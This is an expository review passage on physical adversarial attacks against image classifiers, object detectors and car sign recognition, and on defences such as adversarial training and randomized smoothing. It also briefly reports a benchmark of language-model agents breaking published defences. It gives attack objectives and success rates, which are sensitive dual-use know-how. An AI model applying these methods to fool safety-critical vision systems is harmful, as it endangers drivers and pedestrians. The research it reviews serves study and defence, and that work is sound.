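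The black and white stickers had a perfect score in the lab, but some of the margins were narrow. The American classifier's confidence in the speed limit sign ranged from 37% to 79%, and at the position where it was lowest, "stop" got 31%. The researchers had also cropped every picture by hand to match the framing they used when designing the attack. With random crops, the stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, and a wrong label of any kind 90% and 100% of the time. The tests also did not include a detector, which a car needs to find the sign in the scene before classifying it.

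They also put a sticker on a microwave oven and another on a coffee mug, and tested Inception v3, which others had built. It labelled the microwave a phone from 9 of 10 positions and the mug a cash machine from 10 of 14.

Less conspicuous stickers have been less effective. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) used patches designed to look natural, again with a non-printability score. The classifier correctly identified the sign in 67 of 75 photographs without patches and 34 of 75 with them. A version aimed at the label "pole" produced that label in 26 of 75 photographs.

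### A patch for any scene

RP2 stickers are designed for one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that anyone could print and place in any scene. They dropped the requirement that it be faint and optimised a patch p to maximise

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A resizes and rotates the patch according to the transformation t and pastes it over the picture x at location l. The average runs over random pictures as well as random transformations and locations. This extends EOT by making the background another thing that the attacker doesn't need to know.

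In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Their explanation is that a training photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and an optimised patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. In their digital tests, the patch was also far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster.

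The attacker gives up stealth for this freedom, because the patch is plainly visible. Brown and colleagues argue that this may not matter when nobody checks the pictures, or when people take the patch for art. They disguised one patch as a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its strength. A patch has to be larger to work on a model that the attacker did not optimise against, and they advised keeping the printed version within 20 degrees of upright. It sometimes worked on a phone app with an unknown model, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues reported no measured success rate for the printed patch and had not optimised its colours for printing.

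Researchers have since used universal patches against robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that patches made a real robot fail at tasks such as grasping, although less effectively than in simulation. Real scenes had more clutter, blur and distortion, and the robot smoothed its own movements, which partly corrected the errors. A flat patch also looks different as the camera moves around it. To address this, *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimised the texture of a whole cube or cylinder, as Athalye and colleagues had done for the turtle. In real tests, these objects misled a robot only slightly less effectively than in simulation. *AdvScene* (2026) lists EOT, masks, total variation and the non-printability score among the common tools for physical attacks.

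### A sticker on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera does not need to touch the scene. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and stuck it over a lens. A dot so close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a soft, translucent spot. At each pixel, the spot mixes its own colour with the scene:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × dot colour.

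The opacity α is highest at the centre of the dot and decreases towards the edge. If α is 0.3, a pixel of brightness 200 under a dot of brightness 50 becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155.

This leaves the attacker with little to adjust. Printing a smaller dot makes the spot fainter but no smaller, so fine patterns are impossible. Li and colleagues photographed 50 printed dots to measure the size and opacity of the spots, then kept both fixed and chose only each dot's position and one of ten colours. For each dot in turn, a program tried every colour at every point of a 45 by 45 grid and kept the best combination. Gradient steps then refined the positions.

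The physical test used stickers with six dots and covered five combinations of object and target label, with 1,000 video frames each. On average, the ResNet-50 classifier chose the target label in 52.5% of frames and the correct label in 26.7%. One sticker made it label a keyboard a computer mouse in 548 of the 1,000 frames. The published results do not include matching videos without the sticker, so they don't show how many of the other errors were due to the camera angle. In a digital test on ImageNet photographs of keyboards, simulated dots reduced accuracy from 85% to 48% and raised the share labelled "mouse" from 0% to 36%.

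A lens sticker stays in view wherever the camera points, and someone looking at the picture might take its dots for dust. But the attacker needs physical access to the camera, and each sticker is designed to make the model give one kind of object one particular wrong label. In digital tests, the success rate rose from 27.9% with one dot to 49.6% with ten, but Li and colleagues limited the printed stickers to six dots to keep them inconspicuous.

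## Physical attacks on object detectors, vehicles and face recognition

The stickers that made classifiers mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign were tested on photographs already cropped to the sign. A car first needs an object detector to find the sign, and in 2017 researchers disagreed over whether a printed pattern could fool one. Patterns designed for detectors have since fooled them, though often only at certain distances and angles. Most of the patterns that researchers tried on commercial cars had no effect. The people known to have attacked face recognition for money used masks, wigs and videos instead.

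### Finding an object as well as naming it

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies each region. YOLO lays a grid over the picture and predicts boxes and labels from all the cells at once. Both usually produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so a last step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily.

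Engineers measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 together, so the IoU is 0.67. A box commonly counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so a box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of the sign's width.

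An adversarial pattern has to work off-centre and at different sizes, because that is how it reaches the classifying part of a detector. In a car, other software tracks each object from frame to frame, so a momentary detection failure may not affect what the car does.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on its aim. To hide an object, the attacker has to push all of its boxes below the detector's confidence threshold. If only the highest-scoring box is lowered, non-maximum suppression no longer discards the second-best box, and the detector reports that one instead. To relabel an object, the attacker has to lower the correct label's score in all of these boxes and also produce a high score for the wrong label. Making the detector report an object that isn't there takes only one high-scoring box.

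Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, hid cars from an aerial detector by looking for the patch P that minimises

max(s) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

Here max(s) is the highest objectness score in the picture. A box's objectness score is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. The other terms penalise unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes, and were also used to design the adversarial eyeglass frames. Once the optimisation has lowered the highest score below that of another box, it starts lowering that box's score.

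### The dispute over stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and driving videos. Both detectors found signs covered with a poster or stickers about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues showed video frames instead of detection rates, and thought the result too clear to need a significance test.

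They suspected that the cropping explained the earlier success. Cropping a photograph closely around the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers had barely been tested against either. YOLO, by contrast, used at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction, placed its boxes less precisely and included the sign's surroundings.

Cropping was probably only part of the reason, since the stickers had usually worked with random crops too. Eykholt and colleagues had also computed them for two small classifiers, so running detectors on the same signs tested whether the attack transferred between very different networks. This test could not show how a detector would perform against a pattern made for it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

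Soon afterwards, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, built such an object themselves. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each film. For the frames from 12 films, they computed how each pixel of the sign affected Faster R-CNN's score for "stop sign", mapped those gradients back onto a flat picture of the sign and averaged them. They then changed the picture in hundreds or thousands of steps of one brightness level each.

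A faint change was enough to hide a stop sign from the detector in a single photograph, but a pattern that worked across all the views had to alter the sign drastically. The researchers printed three such signs, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN detected each sign.

| Sign | Altered, in image files | Altered, printed | Unaltered sign nearby |
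|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 | 109 of 187 |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 | 77 of 159 |
| Third, the most heavily altered | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 | 151 of 205 |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly in image files, but only the third clearly reduced detection when printed. Faster R-CNN found the sign with that pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The true effect was probably larger, because the altered sign was 30 inches across and the ordinary one 20, which should have made the altered sign easier to find. The attack worked better in front of trees than against the sky. The detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77 in front of trees, compared with 65 of 132 and 80 of 128 against the sky. When Lu and colleagues confined the pattern to one region of the sign, as a sticker would, the attack rarely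 worked even in image files.

Other groups had more success in 2018. ShapeShifter, by Chen and colleagues, adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN and made it label stop signs as other objects. Woo and Lee cite it as evidence that an attack designed for a detector can remain effective as the view changes. Eykholt and colleagues extended their sticker method, RP2, to YOLO v2. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the extended attack's reported success rates as 63.5% on the detector it was designed for and 18.9% after transfer. These results showed that physical patterns could fool detectors, but an attacker who did not know the detector was still likely to fail.

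### Patches and clothing that hide people

Unlike stop signs, which are flat, rigid and uniform, people come in different shapes, turn around and wear clothes that crease. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces how attackers dealt with these differences. AdvPatch, the first attack on person detectors, pasted one pattern onto every person in a set of training pictures and optimised it for all of them together. The pattern was printed as a square that someone could hold in front of their body. AdvTshirt moved the pattern onto fabric and simulated creases by bending the picture smoothly between control points. AdvTexture repeated the pattern over the whole garment so that some of it would face a camera on any side, and AdvCaT made the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

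In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) assemble camouflage from small tiles, optimising both the tiles and their arrangement. Their program renders the clothed person in three dimensions from many viewpoints, with different backgrounds and lighting. They also had the clothing made and tested it at various distances and angles.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) digitally test a patch that attacks confidence scores, box positions and non-maximum suppression at once. They measure the effect with mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or misplaces its boxes. They count each detector's output on unaltered pictures as 100%. Their patch reduced the score to 0.9% for YOLOv2, 7.0% for YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN. The oldest method, the original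 AdvPatch, already caused much of this drop, reducing the score to 5.7%, 15.8% and 39.4%.

Yan and colleagues' physical test was far more limited. Volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", but a surveillance camera is usually several times further away, where the patch would cover far fewer pixels. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle and reported high success rates, but 18 successes in 20 trials would be consistent with a true success rate between about 68% and 99%.

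A patch also covers part of the person or car, which can hinder a detector whatever is printed on it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, checked for this by pasting plain patches onto the same pictures. Averaged over three detectors, the mAP on a standard dataset was 54.2% with grey patches, 50.5% with white ones and 28.3% with a pattern optimised on two of the three. The pattern's effect therefore went well beyond covering part of the object. For the printed version, they provide only example photographs and describe the success rate as consistently high without giving a number.

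### Distance, angle and the choice of measure

Woo and Lee's aerial study included a larger physical test, with more than 7,000 video frames. It compared a printed sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on a car's roof with three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests the strips did better, lowering the detector's objectness score by an average of 85.5%, against 72.6% for the sheet. Outdoors the sheet did better. Seen from about 40 metres up, cars with the sheet kept 20% to 34% of their normal score, while cars with the strips kept 43% to 75%. From a drone at 60 metres, one car with a roof sheet in direct sunlight kept 75%.

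Woo and Lee conclude that the best placement in a digital test may not be the best in reality, but their mAP figures weaken this contrast. In the digital test, the mAP fell from 56.2% on unaltered pictures to 6.0% with the roof sheet and 7.5% with the strips, so the sheet was already slightly ahead by this measure. Their finding that simulated rain, fog and snow did not improve the patches also depends on the measure, because adding weather during optimisation made the attack weaker by objectness but stronger by mAP. A roof sheet with a random pattern lowered the mAP to 20.0%, which suggests that part of the effect outdoors came from covering the roof.

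*AdvScene* measured how well a fixed patch works as the camera moves, using photographs of printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, taken from many positions. The attacked classifier gave the attacker's label to 62.6% of the photographs taken from less than a metre away and almost straight ahead. The rate was 24.7% from more than 3 metres away, and 0.2% from close up at an angle of 45 degrees or more. A common digital test, which distorts a flat copy of the patch to match the angle and pastes it into the picture, predicted 59.9% for those steep close-up views.

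As an alternative, *AdvScene* builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from photographs, fixes the patch to the object in the model and renders new views. The average success rate was 46.0% in the renderings and 45.3% in the real photographs. Part of this close match comes from errors that cancel out. For nearly frontal views from beyond 3 metres, the success rate was 42.2% in the renderings but 24.7% in the photographs. In a further test, which used only renderings, the researchers hid traffic signs from two detectors in 28 street scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. The patches quickly lost their effect as the view changed, in a different way for each detector.

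### Tests on commercial cars

Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, attacked a complete car in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The team had already broken into the driving computer of a Tesla with software version 2018.6.1, so they could feed the computer altered pictures and read the outputs of its neural networks.

Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to hide a lane line from a Tesla. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but the smallest that worked were conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The team found it easier to create a false line. They stuck a few small markers on the road at a junction and switched on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car treated the markers as a continuation of its right-hand line and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team suspected that Tesla had trained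 the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would make real lines hard to hide. They reasoned that this training might also make the network detect a line from a few marks.

In another test, they triggered the automatic wipers on a dry windscreen by showing the camera a computed texture on a television. Fine black and white dots had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them, but a coarser pattern resembling stone or water worked.

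The lane test proves that the failure was possible with that software, but the lab did not publish the number of attempts, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Tesla replied that drivers can override the system at any time and should be ready to do so.

At the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented the broadest test so far of traffic-sign recognition in ordinary cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and attacked them without knowing anything about their software. They do not say which four they used, but chose them from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign.

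The researchers rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, and computed each on two public detectors. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations three times. They put the stickers on real signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them from about 50 metres away at 5 miles per hour. Every car displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both by hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. FTE failed in every run, although its reported transfer rate was 89.8%.

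Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of those brands.

### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears from view. They placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial and cleared it only after passing its position.

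To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it. If the attack works with probability p₁, p₂ and so on at successive moments, the chance of hiding the sign is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

To invent a sign, the attack needs to succeed only once, so the chance is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

With five moments and an 80% probability of success at each, the attacker hides a real sign 33% of the time but gets a fake one detected 99.97% of the time. This difference is lost when results are averaged over frames. Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks, measured them outdoors on the detectors they were designed for, and calculated the effect of memory at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

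| Attack | Average success per frame | Success at the worst distance | Calculated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 metres | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 metres | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 metres | 5.2% |

RP2 worked in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but the attack would still fail if the car then recognised the sign at 10 metres. SIB can also make a detector report a sign that isn't there. Its calculated success rate for this was 87.6% on a known detector and 64.2% after transfer to another detector, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a sign. Wang and colleagues did not test nonexistent signs on the four cars.

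The formulas treat successive moments as independent, but neighbouring frames look much alike, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next. The real chance of hiding a sign may therefore be higher than the table's figures. Memory also doesn't explain the pattern of results on the roof. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. It is at least as likely that the attacks failed because they did not transfer to unknown software.

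### Face recognition and real fraud

Face-recognition systems also usually begin with a detector, which finds the face before another network compares it with a stored one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry tried to hide a motionless face from such a detector by altering only image files. Small perturbations hid the face in all 60 frames used to optimise them, but the detector still found it in 16 of 20 new frames. Large, obvious perturbations hid it in 19 of those 20. The printed eyeglass frames instead left the face visible and changed whom the recognition network identified.

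Criminals have used simpler methods against face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

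These were evasion attacks, but none of them needed a gradient. A replayed video shows the right face, so the network does not have to mistake one face for another. The attack succeeds if the system fails to detect that no living person is in front of the camera.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone outside research using an optimised pattern on a road sign, clothing or a face. Tesla told Tencent's researchers in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in their report. Carmakers have an interest in giving that answer, and if a sticker makes a car miss a sign, there may be no evidence to distinguish the attack from an ordinary error.

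## Defences against evasion and how they are tested

Most of the stickers that researchers tried on commercial cars failed, probably because they came from attacks on other networks. Attackers may learn more about a carmaker's software, so a defence should work even against someone who knows the network's weights. Few defences do, but the NIST (2025) taxonomy lists three kinds that have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require extra computing time.

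### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, S for the perturbations within the budget, L for the loss and E for the average over the training data. A training step has two parts:

1. Inner search: keep the weights fixed and look for the perturbation of each picture that raises the loss most.
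2. Outer update: keep those altered pictures fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on them.

The next step needs a new search, because the old perturbations were computed for the old weights.

The logistic regression model from the FGSM example shows the effect. Its weights were 2, −1, 1 and −2, and a perturbation of 0.2 per input changed its answer by lowering the score from 0.7 to −0.5. One training step on the altered input, with a step size of 0.5, changes the weights to about 2.12, −0.81, 1.09 and −1.84 and the bias to 0.31. The unaltered input now scores 1.254. The absolute weights add up to 5.876 instead of 6, so the worst perturbation lowers the score by 1.175 to 0.079, which is just high enough for the correct answer. A training step on the unaltered input would instead have increased the sum to 6.066 and left a worst-case score of −0.205.

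Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner search and weighted the losses on unaltered and altered digits equally. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of a maxout network on adversarial MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, though the new network was larger. When the new network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size gave little or no protection, with error rates on adversarial digits of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

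### Why success against FGSM can mislead

The 17.9% came from testing a network on the same attack it had trained on. An attacker computes an FGSM perturbation from the correct label in a single, predictable step, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* called this label leaking, after finding networks that classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. Learning to recognise these perturbations does not help a network against an attack that leaves a different pattern.

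A network can also learn to make the full FGSM step harmless while staying vulnerable to smaller steps. With the one-dimensional loss d − 2d², a step of 0.5 did not raise the loss, but a step of 0.25 reached its peak. When this happens during training, accuracy under stronger attacks can collapse quickly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255, the network classified 80.23% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. Starting the step from a random point did not prevent the collapse, but two other variants of single-step training kept about 30% and 32% accuracy under AutoAttack.

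Mądry and colleagues therefore used PGD for the inner search. Their runs from many starting points had ended at nearly the same loss, so they reasoned that a network that withstood PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried at a budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, now lists the defence at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered the figure by only about two points.

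PGD training is slow because every weight update requires a whole attack. With the usual ten steps, one update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training for too long can also reduce robustness. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a PGD-trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 46.74% but fell to 39.90% by the end of training, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed.

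### Gradient masking

A defence can also stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless to the attacker. This is called gradient masking, and the model still misclassifies the same adversarial examples.

If a defender rounds every input of the logistic regression model to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, a tiny change to an input usually doesn't change the score. The gradient is then zero, and FGSM leaves the input as it is. But rounding doesn't change the earlier adversarial input, (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5), which still scores −0.5. An attacker can find it by running the model with the rounding in place and then backpropagating as if the rounding were not there. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and according to the NIST taxonomy it has defeated several published defences. An attacker could also compute the perturbation on an undefended surrogate,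 or query the model without using gradients.

Other defences make the gradient unreliable by adding randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount before classifying it. The attacker responds with expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over the defender's random choices just as over camera angles. A sign-based attack needs only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient at one pixel averages 0.1 but varies between random draws with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the correct sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 400 draws has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the correct sign 98% of the time.

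A defence can mask gradients by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, does so under certain settings.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. The NIST taxonomy describes how such attacks defeated many of the defences proposed in early research. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 more defences. Detecting adversarial examples turned out to be no easier than classifying them correctly.

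At the lower end of the RobustBench table, four networks from published defences classify between 89% and 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but no more than 1.35% under attack. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after evaluators added restarts.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse added an operation to the most robust CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under AutoAttack appeared to rise from 73.71% to 75.28%. When evaluators used BPDA to get around the new operation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. The accuracy of a defence based on differential equations fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when evaluators transferred perturbations from the network it was built on.

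Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 to catch such errors. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as advising evaluators to adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and check that each has run long enough. Adaptive attacks take expert time, though. RobustBench instead excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying, since these features often hinder attacks without making the model more robust.

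AI agents could supply some of that expert time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences on their own, starting from the defenders' code. Their best agent broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the exercises. The researchers blamed the gap on research code being much messier than the exercises. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can break now, because coding agents have improved so much since then.

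### Randomized smoothing

Adaptive attacks can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it works. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The proof asks how quickly an attacker could reduce this share in the worst case. That case is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. Only the noise in that one direction then matters. For the share to be p, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. If the attacker moves the picture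 a distance r towards the boundary, the share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r, measured in the L2 norm, is smaller than the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows. Averaging over the randomness does not help the attacker here, because the proof already applies to the average.

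A guaranteed L2 radius of 0.32 covers max-norm perturbations of only up to about 1.5/255, because a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by ε has an L2 norm of 55.4ε. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers p.

The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. If the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. Getting the same answer from 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 0.95. Smoothing works for networks of any design, including large ImageNet classifiers, and the NIST taxonomy reports that researchers have improved it by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification.

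### Formal verification

Formal verification analyses a network's computations to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes its prediction for a particular image. It can directly handle budgets measured in the max norm, and its guarantee does not depend on random sampling.

Exact verification is difficult because of the network's nonlinear steps. A hidden unit that replaces negative values with zero either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. If a perturbation could push 30 units either way, an exact method may have to consider up to 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Modern networks have far more units. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, handled only small networks.

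Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit instead. Suppose two units both equal an input x that can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but calculating from the ranges alone gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer until the method can no longer prove that a network is robust, even when it is.

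Engineers can train a network so that the ranges stay narrow. RobustBench includes a small five-layer network of this kind, with a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true one. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, about as many as Mądry and colleagues' network gets right under attack.

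### Robust accuracy in 2026

All the best results on standard benchmarks come from adversarial training, with much larger networks and datasets than those used in 2017. The first row of the table shows the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Dataset and max-norm budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
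| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL ViT-g (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The Swin-L network leads RobustBench's ImageNet table with a score of 62.12%, but that score comes from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse lost its apparent gain on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, so the Swin-L score may also be too high. The AdvXL network is not in that table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained it on a collection of more than a billion web images and tested it with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. They reduced the computation needed by using small images and two-step PGD for most of the training, then finishing with larger images and three-step PGD.

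*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy models lose on unaltered pictures when they are made robust. It compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. On average, the defended models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

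### The limits of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, also estimated how far more computing could take it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, the fit levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

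The researchers suspected that some adversarial pictures no longer matched their labels. Three of them and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 adversarial pictures that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 invalid, either because nothing was recognisable or because the picture now seemed to show something else. Assuming that people would classify all the other test pictures correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scored 79.49% and people scored 96.46%.

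The match between the two limits is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the best network. The human benchmark is also weak, because it relies on three researchers who knew the purpose of the study. The evidence that some pictures are invalid is more direct, and it means that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

The 73.71% is still the highest CIFAR-10 score that has held up against known attacks, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dated from 2024. Fewer submissions could partly explain why the score has not been beaten. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues had seen no sign of a plateau at their largest scale, but did not fit a curve that would predict one.

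### Defences against patches

These scores are of little use for judging robustness to patches. If a patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph and changes each value there by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change is about 43, far larger than any radius in the smoothing example.

A defender can use adversarial training with patches in the inner search, or look for suspicious regions and cover them. Another approach is to combine votes from different parts of the picture and limit how many a patch can affect. Suppose a network classifies a 32-pixel-wide picture 32 times, each time using only a different vertical band 4 pixels wide, and the most common answer is chosen. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps at most 8 bands. Each changed vote can cut the leading answer's margin by at most two, so a margin of more than 16 votes guarantees that the answer stays the same, whatever is printed on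 the patch. The drawback is that the network has to recognise objects from narrow strips.

Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, redesigned traffic signs to make them harder to confuse. Governments could adopt such designs because they decide what signs look like. For each of seven signs, a program tried alternative symbols, trained a network adversarially with each one and kept the symbol that gave the highest robust accuracy. It then adjusted the colours using gradients while training the network. The new signs raised robust accuracy by up to 25.18% over the best existing methods, in tests with faint perturbations and with patches covering about 5% of the image. Accuracy on images that had not been attacked also rose.

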